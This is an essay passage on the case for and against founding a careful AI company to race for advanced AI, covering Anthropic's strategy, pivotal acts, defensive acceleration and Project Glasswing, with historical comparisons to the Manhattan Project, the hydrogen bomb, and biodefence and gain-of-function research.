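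The curse may be weaker than the table suggests. AI founders have read many of the same papers and often worked in the same laboratories, so five of them may hold only two or three independent opinions. Deferring to the majority also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. A rule against acting alone would probably have stopped him. The researchers suspect that people remember mavericks who were right better than those who did harm, but they do not claim to have shown it.

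The same mathematics creates a problem for a general halt. If every developer has to agree to it, the one with the lowest opinion of it can block it. If a halt would be worth +1 and five companies each judge it honestly, with the same errors as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses. A founder who expects a halt to fail may well be right, even if most developers favour it.

### The danger that entry adds

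A company that is more careful than its rivals can still make disaster more likely by competing with them. In the race model described earlier, adding a team usually increased the risk.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that existing companies pose a 30% risk of catastrophe. The new company publishes safety research that cuts this by a third, to 20%. Its presence also hurries its rivals, which raises their risk by a quarter, to 25%. Its own system adds an independent 6% risk. The total is

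1 − (0.75 × 0.94) = 29.5%

The company has improved the world's chances by half a percentage point. If it had raised the rivals' risk by a third instead of a quarter, the total would be 31%, and staying out would have been safer. Nobody can measure such effects precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had to avoid letting research done for safety speed up the release of dangerous technology. It generally did not publish work that made AI more capable. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, and began releasing it only once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. That safeguard did not last, and Anthropic has since released models that it described as advancing the frontier.

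Andy Matuschak, in notes headed *Anthropic*, found the document unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. He expected the company's founders, funders and employees to face strong pressure to go faster. He also wanted to know why other laboratories would pay attention to safety work that Anthropic published. Amodei's later claim that a leading company pulls competitors towards better practices addresses the question about other laboratories, but not the concern about pressure inside the company.

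A company might reply that it speeds up AI by too little to matter. Glover has a story about this kind of reasoning. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so when they return a week later and find 100 beans on each of the 100 plates, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, although the villagers have again lost their lunch.

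Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm. He calls this the *principle of divisibility*, and it applies wherever harm is a matter of degree, as with lost time for safety research. If ten companies together bring AGI forward by five years, each is responsible for about six months, even if no single company's contribution is noticeable.

A company may also be able to help without racing. In another of Grace's models, an unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A rival puts all its effort into speed. A company that does the same has an even chance of winning. A company that works only on safety is certain to lose, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival. In this case the company should work only on safety, because making the winner half safe is worth more than an even chance of winning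 with no safety.

Grace says her models probably aren't very good, but this one shows that a company can do more for safety by losing a race, even to a rival it has good reason to distrust. The result depends on whether a company that isn't racing can produce safety work that a frontier developer would find useful.

### What a place at the frontier offers

Anthropic argues that safety researchers need frontier models. Some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the company expects that convincing evidence of the danger can come only from working with them. Ordinary customer access would not be enough,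 because researchers need to examine a model's internals and retrain it.

These are good reasons for researchers to have access to frontier models, but they are reasons to found a company only if nobody else will provide that access. A government laboratory could train large models for safety research, or a law could require developers to open theirs to outside researchers, without adding a commercial competitor. But neither option was available on any scale when Anthropic's founders started it in 2021.

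The company does not know how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, so it plans for three possibilities.

| Scenario | Assumption | Anthropic's intended role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing safety methods are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and reduce nearer-term harms |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough work can prevent it | Identify dangers, and find and spread safe ways to train AI |
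| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system far more capable than people | Gather evidence and raise the alarm |

A careful company's presence at the frontier helps most if AI is hard but possible to make safe. If it is easy, there is little risk of catastrophe for the company to reduce. If AI is impossible to make safe, every frontier developer is working towards a system that nobody should build, and a careful developer can help most by persuading the others to stop.

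A warning from a company that would lose money by giving it should carry unusual weight. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. The evidence could therefore appear only when the dangerous system is nearly finished. By then, the people who have to recognise the evidence will be under the financial pressures that Matuschak described. Anthropic responds by assuming that it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence that it isn't. A company that followed this rule strictly might have to stop development long before its competitors did.

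Protection might not require building the most dangerous kind of AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) blame much of the danger on *agents*, AI systems that plan and act to achieve goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause harm, and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set.

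If this works, a builder could protect people without entering the race to build more capable agents. But Bengio and colleagues are proposing a research plan, and they still have to show that a system this capable can be kept free of hidden goals. The guardrail would also protect people only from agents whose developers had installed it, so a founder who mainly fears a reckless rival will still want something that works without the rival's cooperation.

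### Bigger fears call for bigger protection

An imperfect defence seems less helpful the more complete the feared catastrophe is. Suppose that 100 laboratories each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does within a year is 63%. A safety programme that removes the danger from 90 of them lowers that chance to 10%. This would be an enormous success against most hazards, but it is nowhere near enough if the catastrophe is human extinction, because even a single remaining laboratory would have a 39% chance of causing it within fifty years. Someone who accepts these numbers will look for a way to control every laboratory on Earth.

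The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning furthest in 2019 with his *vulnerable world hypothesis*. He compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people get much better at policing individuals and governing the world as a whole. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

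Bostrom considers surveillance of everybody as one remedy. In his most extreme illustration, each person wears a device that lets officials watch for attempts to cause mass destruction. He did not recommend introducing it now. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stresses that Bostrom called mass surveillance necessary only where one malicious use of a biological technology could start a pandemic that killed billions.

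The commenter also quotes Bostrom's view that the case for surveillance and global governance grows roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A vivid scenario that raised a reader's estimate from 5% to 30% would therefore make that case about six times as strong, even if the scenario contained no evidence that surveillance would work. Bostrom also notes that a government able to detect every would-be mass murderer could detect every political opponent, so surveillance might replace the risk of devastation with a risk of permanent tyranny.

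Yudkowsky envisioned a protective use of AI called a *pivotal act*, a single decisive action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He has illustrated the scale required with the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI, though he did not present this as his actual plan. Such an act would require a very powerful system, and its builders would have to trust it on its first serious use.

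In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act makes a team more dangerous. If competitors learn that a company plans to shut them down by force, they have reason to race, spy or attack first. The plan can also damage trust inside the company, since whoever controls the system when it is used would have power over everyone else. Both dangers arise long before the system works, even if it never does.

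Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends changing humanity's course through many actions by many people and institutions. He accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and involve less extreme risks. It would also avoid the unilateralist's curse. A pivotal act is especially prone to that problem because one team would decide for everyone, and its decision might be impossible to reverse.

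The disagreement is partly about how much time is left. If several companies are months away from building a dangerous system, and the first one would kill everyone, a process that involves many institutions may be too slow. Secretly preparing to disable competitors looks reckless if there are years left. Yudkowsky and Soares now argue for an international ban on superintelligence, which would leave it to governments to stop developers.

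In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a narrower kind of protection called *defensive acceleration*, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. A better air filter can be useful without dominating the world. Nobody else feels threatened by it, and if it fails, people are usually no worse off than before.

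Someone who believes that a single failure would be fatal may find defenses such as air filters and secure software inadequate, since they could not reliably stop a hostile superintelligence. Two equally risk-averse people could therefore support very different projects because they imagine catastrophes of different sizes. One might pay for vaccines to limit a severe pandemic, while the other might seek control over all AI development to prevent extinction.

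Defensive acceleration is harder to apply to general-purpose AI than to vaccines. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps attackers as well as defenders, so a developer who wants to favour defenders has to control who gets access.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own software. The programme, Project Glasswing, resembled defensive acceleration much more than a pivotal act, since it gave defenders a head start without trying to stop anyone from building a similar model.

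The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Those seven months support both sides of the argument about entry. If another developer would have reached the same ability on trend, Glasswing gave defenders time to prepare that a less careful company might not have given them. But the figure also suggests that Anthropic created a dangerous ability seven months early, so defenders needed some of that head start only because the company had built the model.

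An attacker can succeed with one flaw, while a defender has to find and repair as many as possible. A model that has improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them may therefore favour attackers, although a working exploit helps defenders decide what to repair first. This possible advantage for attackers made Anthropic's control over access especially important.

On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If the safeguards worked, defenders kept much of their advantage, because the public could not use the new model's full hacking ability. If attackers got around them, the advantage had lasted about two months, and large organisations can take longer than that to repair old software.

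Glasswing is evidence that a frontier developer can hold back a dangerous product and use it for protection first. It is weaker evidence that the developer's existence makes the world safer, which depends on when somebody else would have built such a model and what they would have done with it. The programme also did not bind other developers, any of whom could have ended the defenders' head start by releasing a comparable model without restrictions.

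## The atomic bomb and the risks its builders accepted

In 2015, Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The original Manhattan Project allows a better test of the case for building than Project Glasswing does. The physicists who first called for an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one, and the Allies later captured enough German scientists and papers to learn how real that danger had been.

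### Two warnings about Germany

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he had prepared with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. It included one vivid scenario, in which a single bomb carried by boat destroys a whole port. Einstein (1939) also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that a senior German official's son worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American research. This evidence suggested that Germany was interested in uranium, but not that it was close to building a bomb.

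Einstein and Szilard asked Roosevelt for fairly little. According to the Library of Congress (2020), they told him that the United States lacked good uranium ore, and asked him to appoint someone to liaise with the physicists and, less directly, to provide money. Their letter did not reach him until October, after the war in Europe had begun. Roosevelt set up a committee, but American work on the bomb stayed small for about two years.

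Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote the second warning in March 1940. They had worked out that a bomb made from uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, was feasible. They did not know whether Germany was developing the same weapon or whether nobody there had realised that separating out the uranium-235 would make one possible. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) therefore urged secrecy, because a rumour might lead a German scientist to the same idea.

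Frisch and Peierls argued from the assumption that Germany had the bomb or would get it. No shelter could protect large numbers of people, so they thought the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. They wanted Britain to start production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with one. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* recounts that they doubted Britain should use such a weapon, because the radiation would probably kill many civilians.

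This is an early version of the case for a protective system. It depends only on the chance of a German bomb being too large to ignore, not on an estimate of that chance. Frisch and Peierls did consider one way their own work could add to the danger, which was that a rumour about it might tip off the Germans. But their argument for building the bomb did not address what would happen if Germany lost the war and the bomb remained.

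The memorandum seems to have moved governments further than the letter did. According to the Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*, all the histories of the period acknowledge the memorandum's part in setting up Britain's MAUD Committee, which studied the bomb, and then the British and American bomb projects. Both documents warned of a German bomb, but only Frisch and Peierls showed in any detail how someone could make one. Their physics made both German and Allied success look more likely, and officials apparently needed to believe in both before they would spend much.

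Of the frightened governments, only the United States could afford the whole programme, although Britain was within range of German bombers and had the better analysis first. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024), the physicist Michael Wiescher puts the cost at about $2 billion and the workforce at more than 125,000. As with the travellers after September 11, how these governments acted on their fear depended on the options available to them.

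### What the Allies were racing against

Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The American project became a full-scale industrial effort that same year, so the Americans spent most of the Manhattan Project racing a competitor that had mostly given up.

The Allies got firm evidence of this from Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies to look for German nuclear research. Its findings convinced General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves's biographer Stan Norris, in a comment on a post by the historian Alex Wellerstein, dates this to around the beginning of December 1944 and says Groves tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working.

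The original fear was reasonable, even though Germany never built a bomb. German chemists had discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, and Germany had first-rate physicists and a supply of ore. Someone who put the chance of a German bomb at 20% in 1940 might have been making a good estimate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that he would have "never lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail. That is unusually direct testimony that the prospect of a German bomb decided the matter for him, though he gave it after he had come to regret the letter.

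Some evidence against a German bomb was available before the Alsos findings. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, arrived in early 1944 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He saw how much effort the Americans needed, even with their industry untouched by bombing, and concluded that Germany was very unlikely to be close. He still stayed for most of a year because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut to a bomb.

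### Why the work went on

Late in 1944 the leader of the British team, James Chadwick, told Rotblat of an intelligence report that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Within days Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Rotblat Account* also describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for eight months after that dinner, so the news about Germany seems to explain his departure better than Groves's remark does.

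Rotblat's account may be too neat. In it, he responded to a changed estimate of the danger, as a builder should. He joined because of the threat from a rival and left when that threat had gone. But he did not publish this account until 1985, and he warned that it left out personal matters of some importance. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that the project pushed him out. French scientists attached to the British effort wanted to return to Paris, where their old boss was a known Communist. Groves objected, and Chadwick could calm the row by removing everyone who was not British, including Rotblat, who had refused to give up his Polish nationality. Both explanations could be true, since Rotblat may have been eager to leave when it also suited the project to remove him.

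The reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying are more informative than his departure. Many had joined mainly because they feared Germany would build a bomb. When Rotblat asked why they did not leave too, they most often cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the predictions would come true, and would leave the debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let other people decide what happened to their work.

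Four decades later, Rotblat was recalling the motives of people he disagreed with, but some of them described themselves in similar terms. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) reproduces a passage in which one told an interviewer that they had worked like "automatons" programmed to do one thing. In a postwar speech later reprinted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, called the work an "organic necessity" and said that a scientist cannot stop such a thing.

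Secrecy explains some of the delay in reacting, but only up to a point:

| Date | The German threat | The American project |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Germany had mostly given up, but the Allies did not know | Expanded to full scale |
| December 1944 | Groves was convinced that there was no German bomb | Rotblat left and work continued |
| May 1945 | Germany surrendered, as everyone knew | Work continued |
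| July 1945 | None | Tested the first bomb |
| August 1945 | None | Supplied the two bombs dropped on Japan |

From May 1945, scientists could no longer have been working to get the bomb before Hitler. But the pressure to finish continued, partly because officials wanted Truman to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam.

The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, since ending it quickly would save lives. In the builder's comparison, though, it belongs with the benefits (B), not with the danger of letting a rival build first (q), which was why many of the scientists had joined. People had justified the project as protection against one catastrophe, and by the time that catastrophe became impossible, the project had acquired other purposes. Many of the scientists had also begun to worry about a nuclear arms race after the war, according to CERN Courier.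 That fear could be a reason to seek international control of the bomb or, for someone who thought as Groves did, to stay ahead.

Fear of Germany therefore explains why the project began when it did and probably why it was so large. It explains little about the last eight months, when the war in the Pacific, the momentum of an enormous organisation and the wish to see the bomb work were enough to keep the project going.

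### Would the bomb set fire to the air?

The same physicists also had to consider whether their own work could cause a catastrophe. In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski (*The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight participants besides Oppenheimer). They were already discussing a far bigger weapon, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, causing its nuclei to fuse and release more energy. Teller asked whether the heat might also ignite the nitrogen in the air.

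If a bomb started a self-sustaining fire in the atmosphere, it would spread and kill everyone. Bethe told the journalist John Horgan in 1991 that Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe the two men discussing the problem at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan and concluding that they needed more experiments to rule it out. Because they feared Germany, they saw no option but to press ahead with the bomb while they tried to measure the risk, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

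Bethe, meanwhile, had calculated that ignition was "incredibly unlikely". He soon persuaded Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he returned. Konopinski later studied the question more carefully at Los Alamos, and in 1946 he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a secret report.

The argument compares two rates. Fusing nitrogen nuclei release energy, which heats the surrounding air and could make more nuclei fuse. But the hot particles also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and air is so transparent to X-rays that the energy escapes. The fire can spread only if

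energy released by fusion > energy lost as radiation

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the *safety factor*, fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. Reaching that temperature would have required a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. A bomb that large would also cause further cooling through Compton scattering, in which electrons lose energy to light.

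They still allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called further work highly desirable, as Wellerstein points out on his blog Restricted Data. In the early 1950s researchers at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reactions and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Igniting the sea would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium as the sea contains.

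The builders were right that ignition would not happen, but they expressed varying degrees of confidence about it. Bethe said in 1991 that he had been completely certain of this at Trinity, the first test of the bomb, on 16 July 1945, and had worried only that a part he had helped design would fail. He was more guarded in the months after the war, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In March 1946, he called public concern about it "very well taken" (Bethe, 1946). By 1976 he was writing that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was trying to promote the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to exaggerate the earlier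 risk.

At Trinity, Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. But when the flash lasted longer than he expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, first thought that the atmosphere had ignited.

### Three in a million

The number people remember comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that Compton would not go ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth was more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculations came out slightly lower and the project continued. She also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

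If the account is true, it is a rare case of builders of a dangerous technology stating the risk they would accept as a number. Fear of Germany did not raise that number very far. Compton would not accept more than a tiny chance of extinction to prevent a victory for Hitler, however likely that victory was. Amodei's 25% is about 80,000 times higher than Compton's limit, though the two are not strictly comparable because Amodei's figure covers every developer's AI and also includes outcomes short of extinction.

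There is good reason to doubt that anyone ever used the limit. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and told Horgan that Compton had seen neither his calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. The surviving report compares energy gained with energy lost, and converting its safety factor of 1.6 into odds of three in a million would require a further judgement about how wrong the physics might be. The figure also varies between accounts. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

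Compton may well have told Buck something like this about the risk he would have tolerated. But nobody seems to have found a wartime document that sets the limit or a calculation that meets it, so it is safer to treat the limit as a recollection than as a rule the project followed.

It would also have been a very hard rule to satisfy. A calculation can show that a disaster is impossible and still contain a mistake, so

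Chance of disaster = chance if the calculation is sound × chance that it is sound + chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed

Suppose ignition is impossible if the calculation is sound, but there is one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and a flawed calculation would leave a 1% chance of ignition. The total risk is ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit of three in a million. To get below that limit, the physicists would have needed to trust an argument about unmeasured reactions more than most people can reasonably trust any new calculation. According to a reader's comment on Restricted Data, Daniel Ellsberg similarly wrote that the experimenters knew an error or omission could make the real odds significantly higher than the theorists' figure.

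According to the same comment, Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists ever told American civilian leaders about the question. Hitler did hear of it. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Werner Heisenberg, a leading German physicist, could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth turning into a star. In America, a few physicists decided among themselves about a risk to everyone alive. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who had no part in the calculations, objected to this attitude before an underwater test in 1946. He wrote that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak.

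When the bomb's builders feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, they calculated whether it could, and they went on because they believed they had disproved it. The record does not show that they accepted a risk of ignition out of fear of Germany, though that fear was the reason given in 1942 for continuing to build while they checked. That reason no longer applied by July 1945. If any risk of ignition remained at Trinity, the builders took it to end the war with Japan and to have a working bomb.

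Fallout, a more ordinary danger, got less attention from the bomb's builders than the chance of igniting the atmosphere. The Trinity test exposed hundreds of thousands of people in New Mexico to radiation. The planners knew little about fallout and monitored few places, and later studies suggest that it probably caused several hundred cancers. Putting ignition first was defensible, because a three-in-a-million risk to the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive works out at about 7,000 expected deaths. But most of the physicists had dismissed ignition long before the test, so they had time to consider the people downwind.

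### The hydrogen bomb

After the war, Teller kept pressing for the hydrogen bomb, which the Berkeley group had discussed. Its power would be measured in millions of tons of TNT, while an atomic bomb's is usually measured in thousands. Physicists who followed Oppenheimer thought atomic bombs were enough for any future war, according to *John Ward* (2020), while Teller's camp thought the country needed the hydrogen bomb.

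In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than many Americans had expected. That October the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met to consider a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The members thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight present recommended against it.

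Six of the advisers, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the hydrogen bomb "might become a weapon of genocide". They thought building it would protect nobody, because it would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and America's large stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reply if the Soviets ever used one. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop one. The United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, so checking compliance would not depend on trust.

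The military chiefs thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb when the United States did not. Teller recruited scientists by warning that America might fall dangerously behind. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the bomb would go ahead. Two days later British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviets. His arrest made the danger of falling behind seem even greater.

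Fear of a rival explains the decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb better than it explains the last months of the Manhattan Project. The United States had no war with the Soviet Union to end quickly and no nearly finished bomb to test, since the existing design did not work. This time there was also a real rival, as Soviet scientists were already studying a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped build it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and carried on. If he was right, Fermi and Rabi's bargain would have failed, but nobody tested it by making the offer.

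Curiosity became a motive later. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing it. He explained why at a government hearing in 1954, where his earlier opposition counted against him. When you see something "technically sweet", he said, you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He thought the same had been true of the atomic bomb, and could not remember anyone who opposed making it.

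## Biodefence, missile defence and biology: when warnings drove work and when they stopped it

Warnings of catastrophe have led people both to pursue large projects and to stop research. The builders of the atomic bomb carried on even after the danger they feared was gone. In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of the most promising experiments in their field. They could point to no accident and were only guessing at what might go wrong, but their colleagues stopped. Dread of nuclear war in the early 1980s and the anthrax letters of 2001 each led the American government to start a huge protective project. A 2024 warning about "mirror life" led scientists to hold back.

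### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Soon after the September 11 attacks in 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Officials could already picture a much larger attack. In June of that year, former senior officials had acted out a smallpox attack on the United States in an exercise called Dark Winter, in which the disease reached 25 states within two weeks.

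Congress responded in 2004 by setting aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological weapons. Spending on new biodefence research came to about $1 billion a year, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

Researchers who test vaccines against a dangerous microbe usually need the live microbe, so the programme needed more *high-containment laboratories*. Level 3 laboratories handle microbes that can spread through the air and may kill, including anthrax in riskier experiments. Level 4 laboratories handle the most dangerous ones, such as Ebola. The audit's figures show how fast both kinds grew:

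| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 laboratories in state public health systems | 69 in 2001 | 139 in 2003 |
| Level 3 laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control | 415 in 2004 | 1,362 in 2008 |
| People approved to work with listed microbes at registered sites | 8,335 in 2004 | 10,365 in 2008 |
| Level 4 laboratories | 7 in 2009 | 13 once planned ones opened |

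The tripling between 2004 and 2008 probably overstates the growth in dangerous work. Some sites counted a single room as a laboratory and others a whole suite, and the number of approved people rose by only 24%. But the register left out every level 3 laboratory that did not hold a listed microbe, and nobody knew how many there were.

Each agency had worked out what it needed for its own mission, but GAO found that none was responsible for the combined risk. If each registered laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a serious escape (an invented figure), the chance of at least one escape in a year would be 34% with 415 laboratories and 74% with 1,362. The total risk could therefore more than double even if each laboratory were as safe as before and each decision to build one looked sensible.

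Congress also tightened the rules on handling the microbes. Earlier rules had covered only transfers, but a 2002 law made laboratories register if they possessed listed microbes and had the FBI check the people who worked with them. The letters therefore made the government more careful about each laboratory but also more willing to have many of them.

In February 2010 the Justice Department closed its investigation and concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters alone. Ivins, who had killed himself in 2008, was an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Investigators suggested that he had wanted to rescue his vaccine programme, which was failing before the attacks and revived after them. If they were right, the danger came from within the biodefence system and there was no foreign attacker, just as there had been no German bomb close to completion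 in 1944. The government had responded to the letters by greatly expanding that system.

The case against Ivins never reached a court, and part of the science behind it is open to question. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in his care by comparing rare genetic variants, then asked the National Research Council to review its methods. *Science review casts doubt on 2001 anthrax case* (Sheridan, 2011) reports that the reviewers concluded nobody could say definitely where the anthrax came from "based on the available scientific evidence alone". They did not assess the other evidence, such as his emails and his late nights in the laboratory, so their review weakens the case but does not clear him.

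The strongest alternative explanation for the laboratories is that they would have been built anyway. According to a later GAO report, the expansion began in the 1990s and accelerated after the letters. Diseases such as SARS, which spread to some thirty countries in 2003, gave governments another reason to build. The state laboratories are the best evidence that the letters mattered, because the count of them starts in 2001. The number barely changed in the first year, then nearly doubled as states spent federal emergency preparedness money. But nobody can separate the effect of the letters from that of September 11, which happened a week before the first ones were posted.

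### Making bird flu more contagious

Some research meant to protect people from pandemics could also start one. H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, announced that they had altered the virus so it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped to learn which mutations in wild viruses should worry health officials. Critics feared the altered virus would escape, or that somebody would copy it.

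An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then supported publishing revised versions. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the researchers voluntarily stopped this work in January 2012 and resumed about a year later. Rules and pauses in federal funding followed over the next decade but did not settle the argument.

The argument resembles the builder's comparison, with natural flu in place of the reckless rival. No agreement can stop flu from evolving, but flu also won't evolve faster because a laboratory in Rotterdam speeds up its work. The question is then just whether the experiments reduce the danger from natural flu by more than they add through accidents and misuse. Nobody can measure either quantity. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes the risks as difficult to calculate and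 scientists as divided about the benefits. The dispute grew more bitter after Covid-19, which many experts acknowledge might have begun with an accident at a Chinese laboratory.

By 2025, sceptics of gain-of-function research were in charge of US policy on it. When President Trump signed an order against "dangerous gain-of-function research" that May, Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that such work "does not protect us from pandemics". Reason (2025) reported that the government then missed its own deadlines for new rules.

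The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of 20 July 2026 bars federal funding for work that is meant to make a microbe more transmissible, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. The ban also covers other changes, such as making a microbe resist treatment. Work that only might have these results needs review by an independent panel. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

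Privately funded work is still legal, because stopping it would take an act of Congress. Designing a microbe purely on a computer is generally allowed too.

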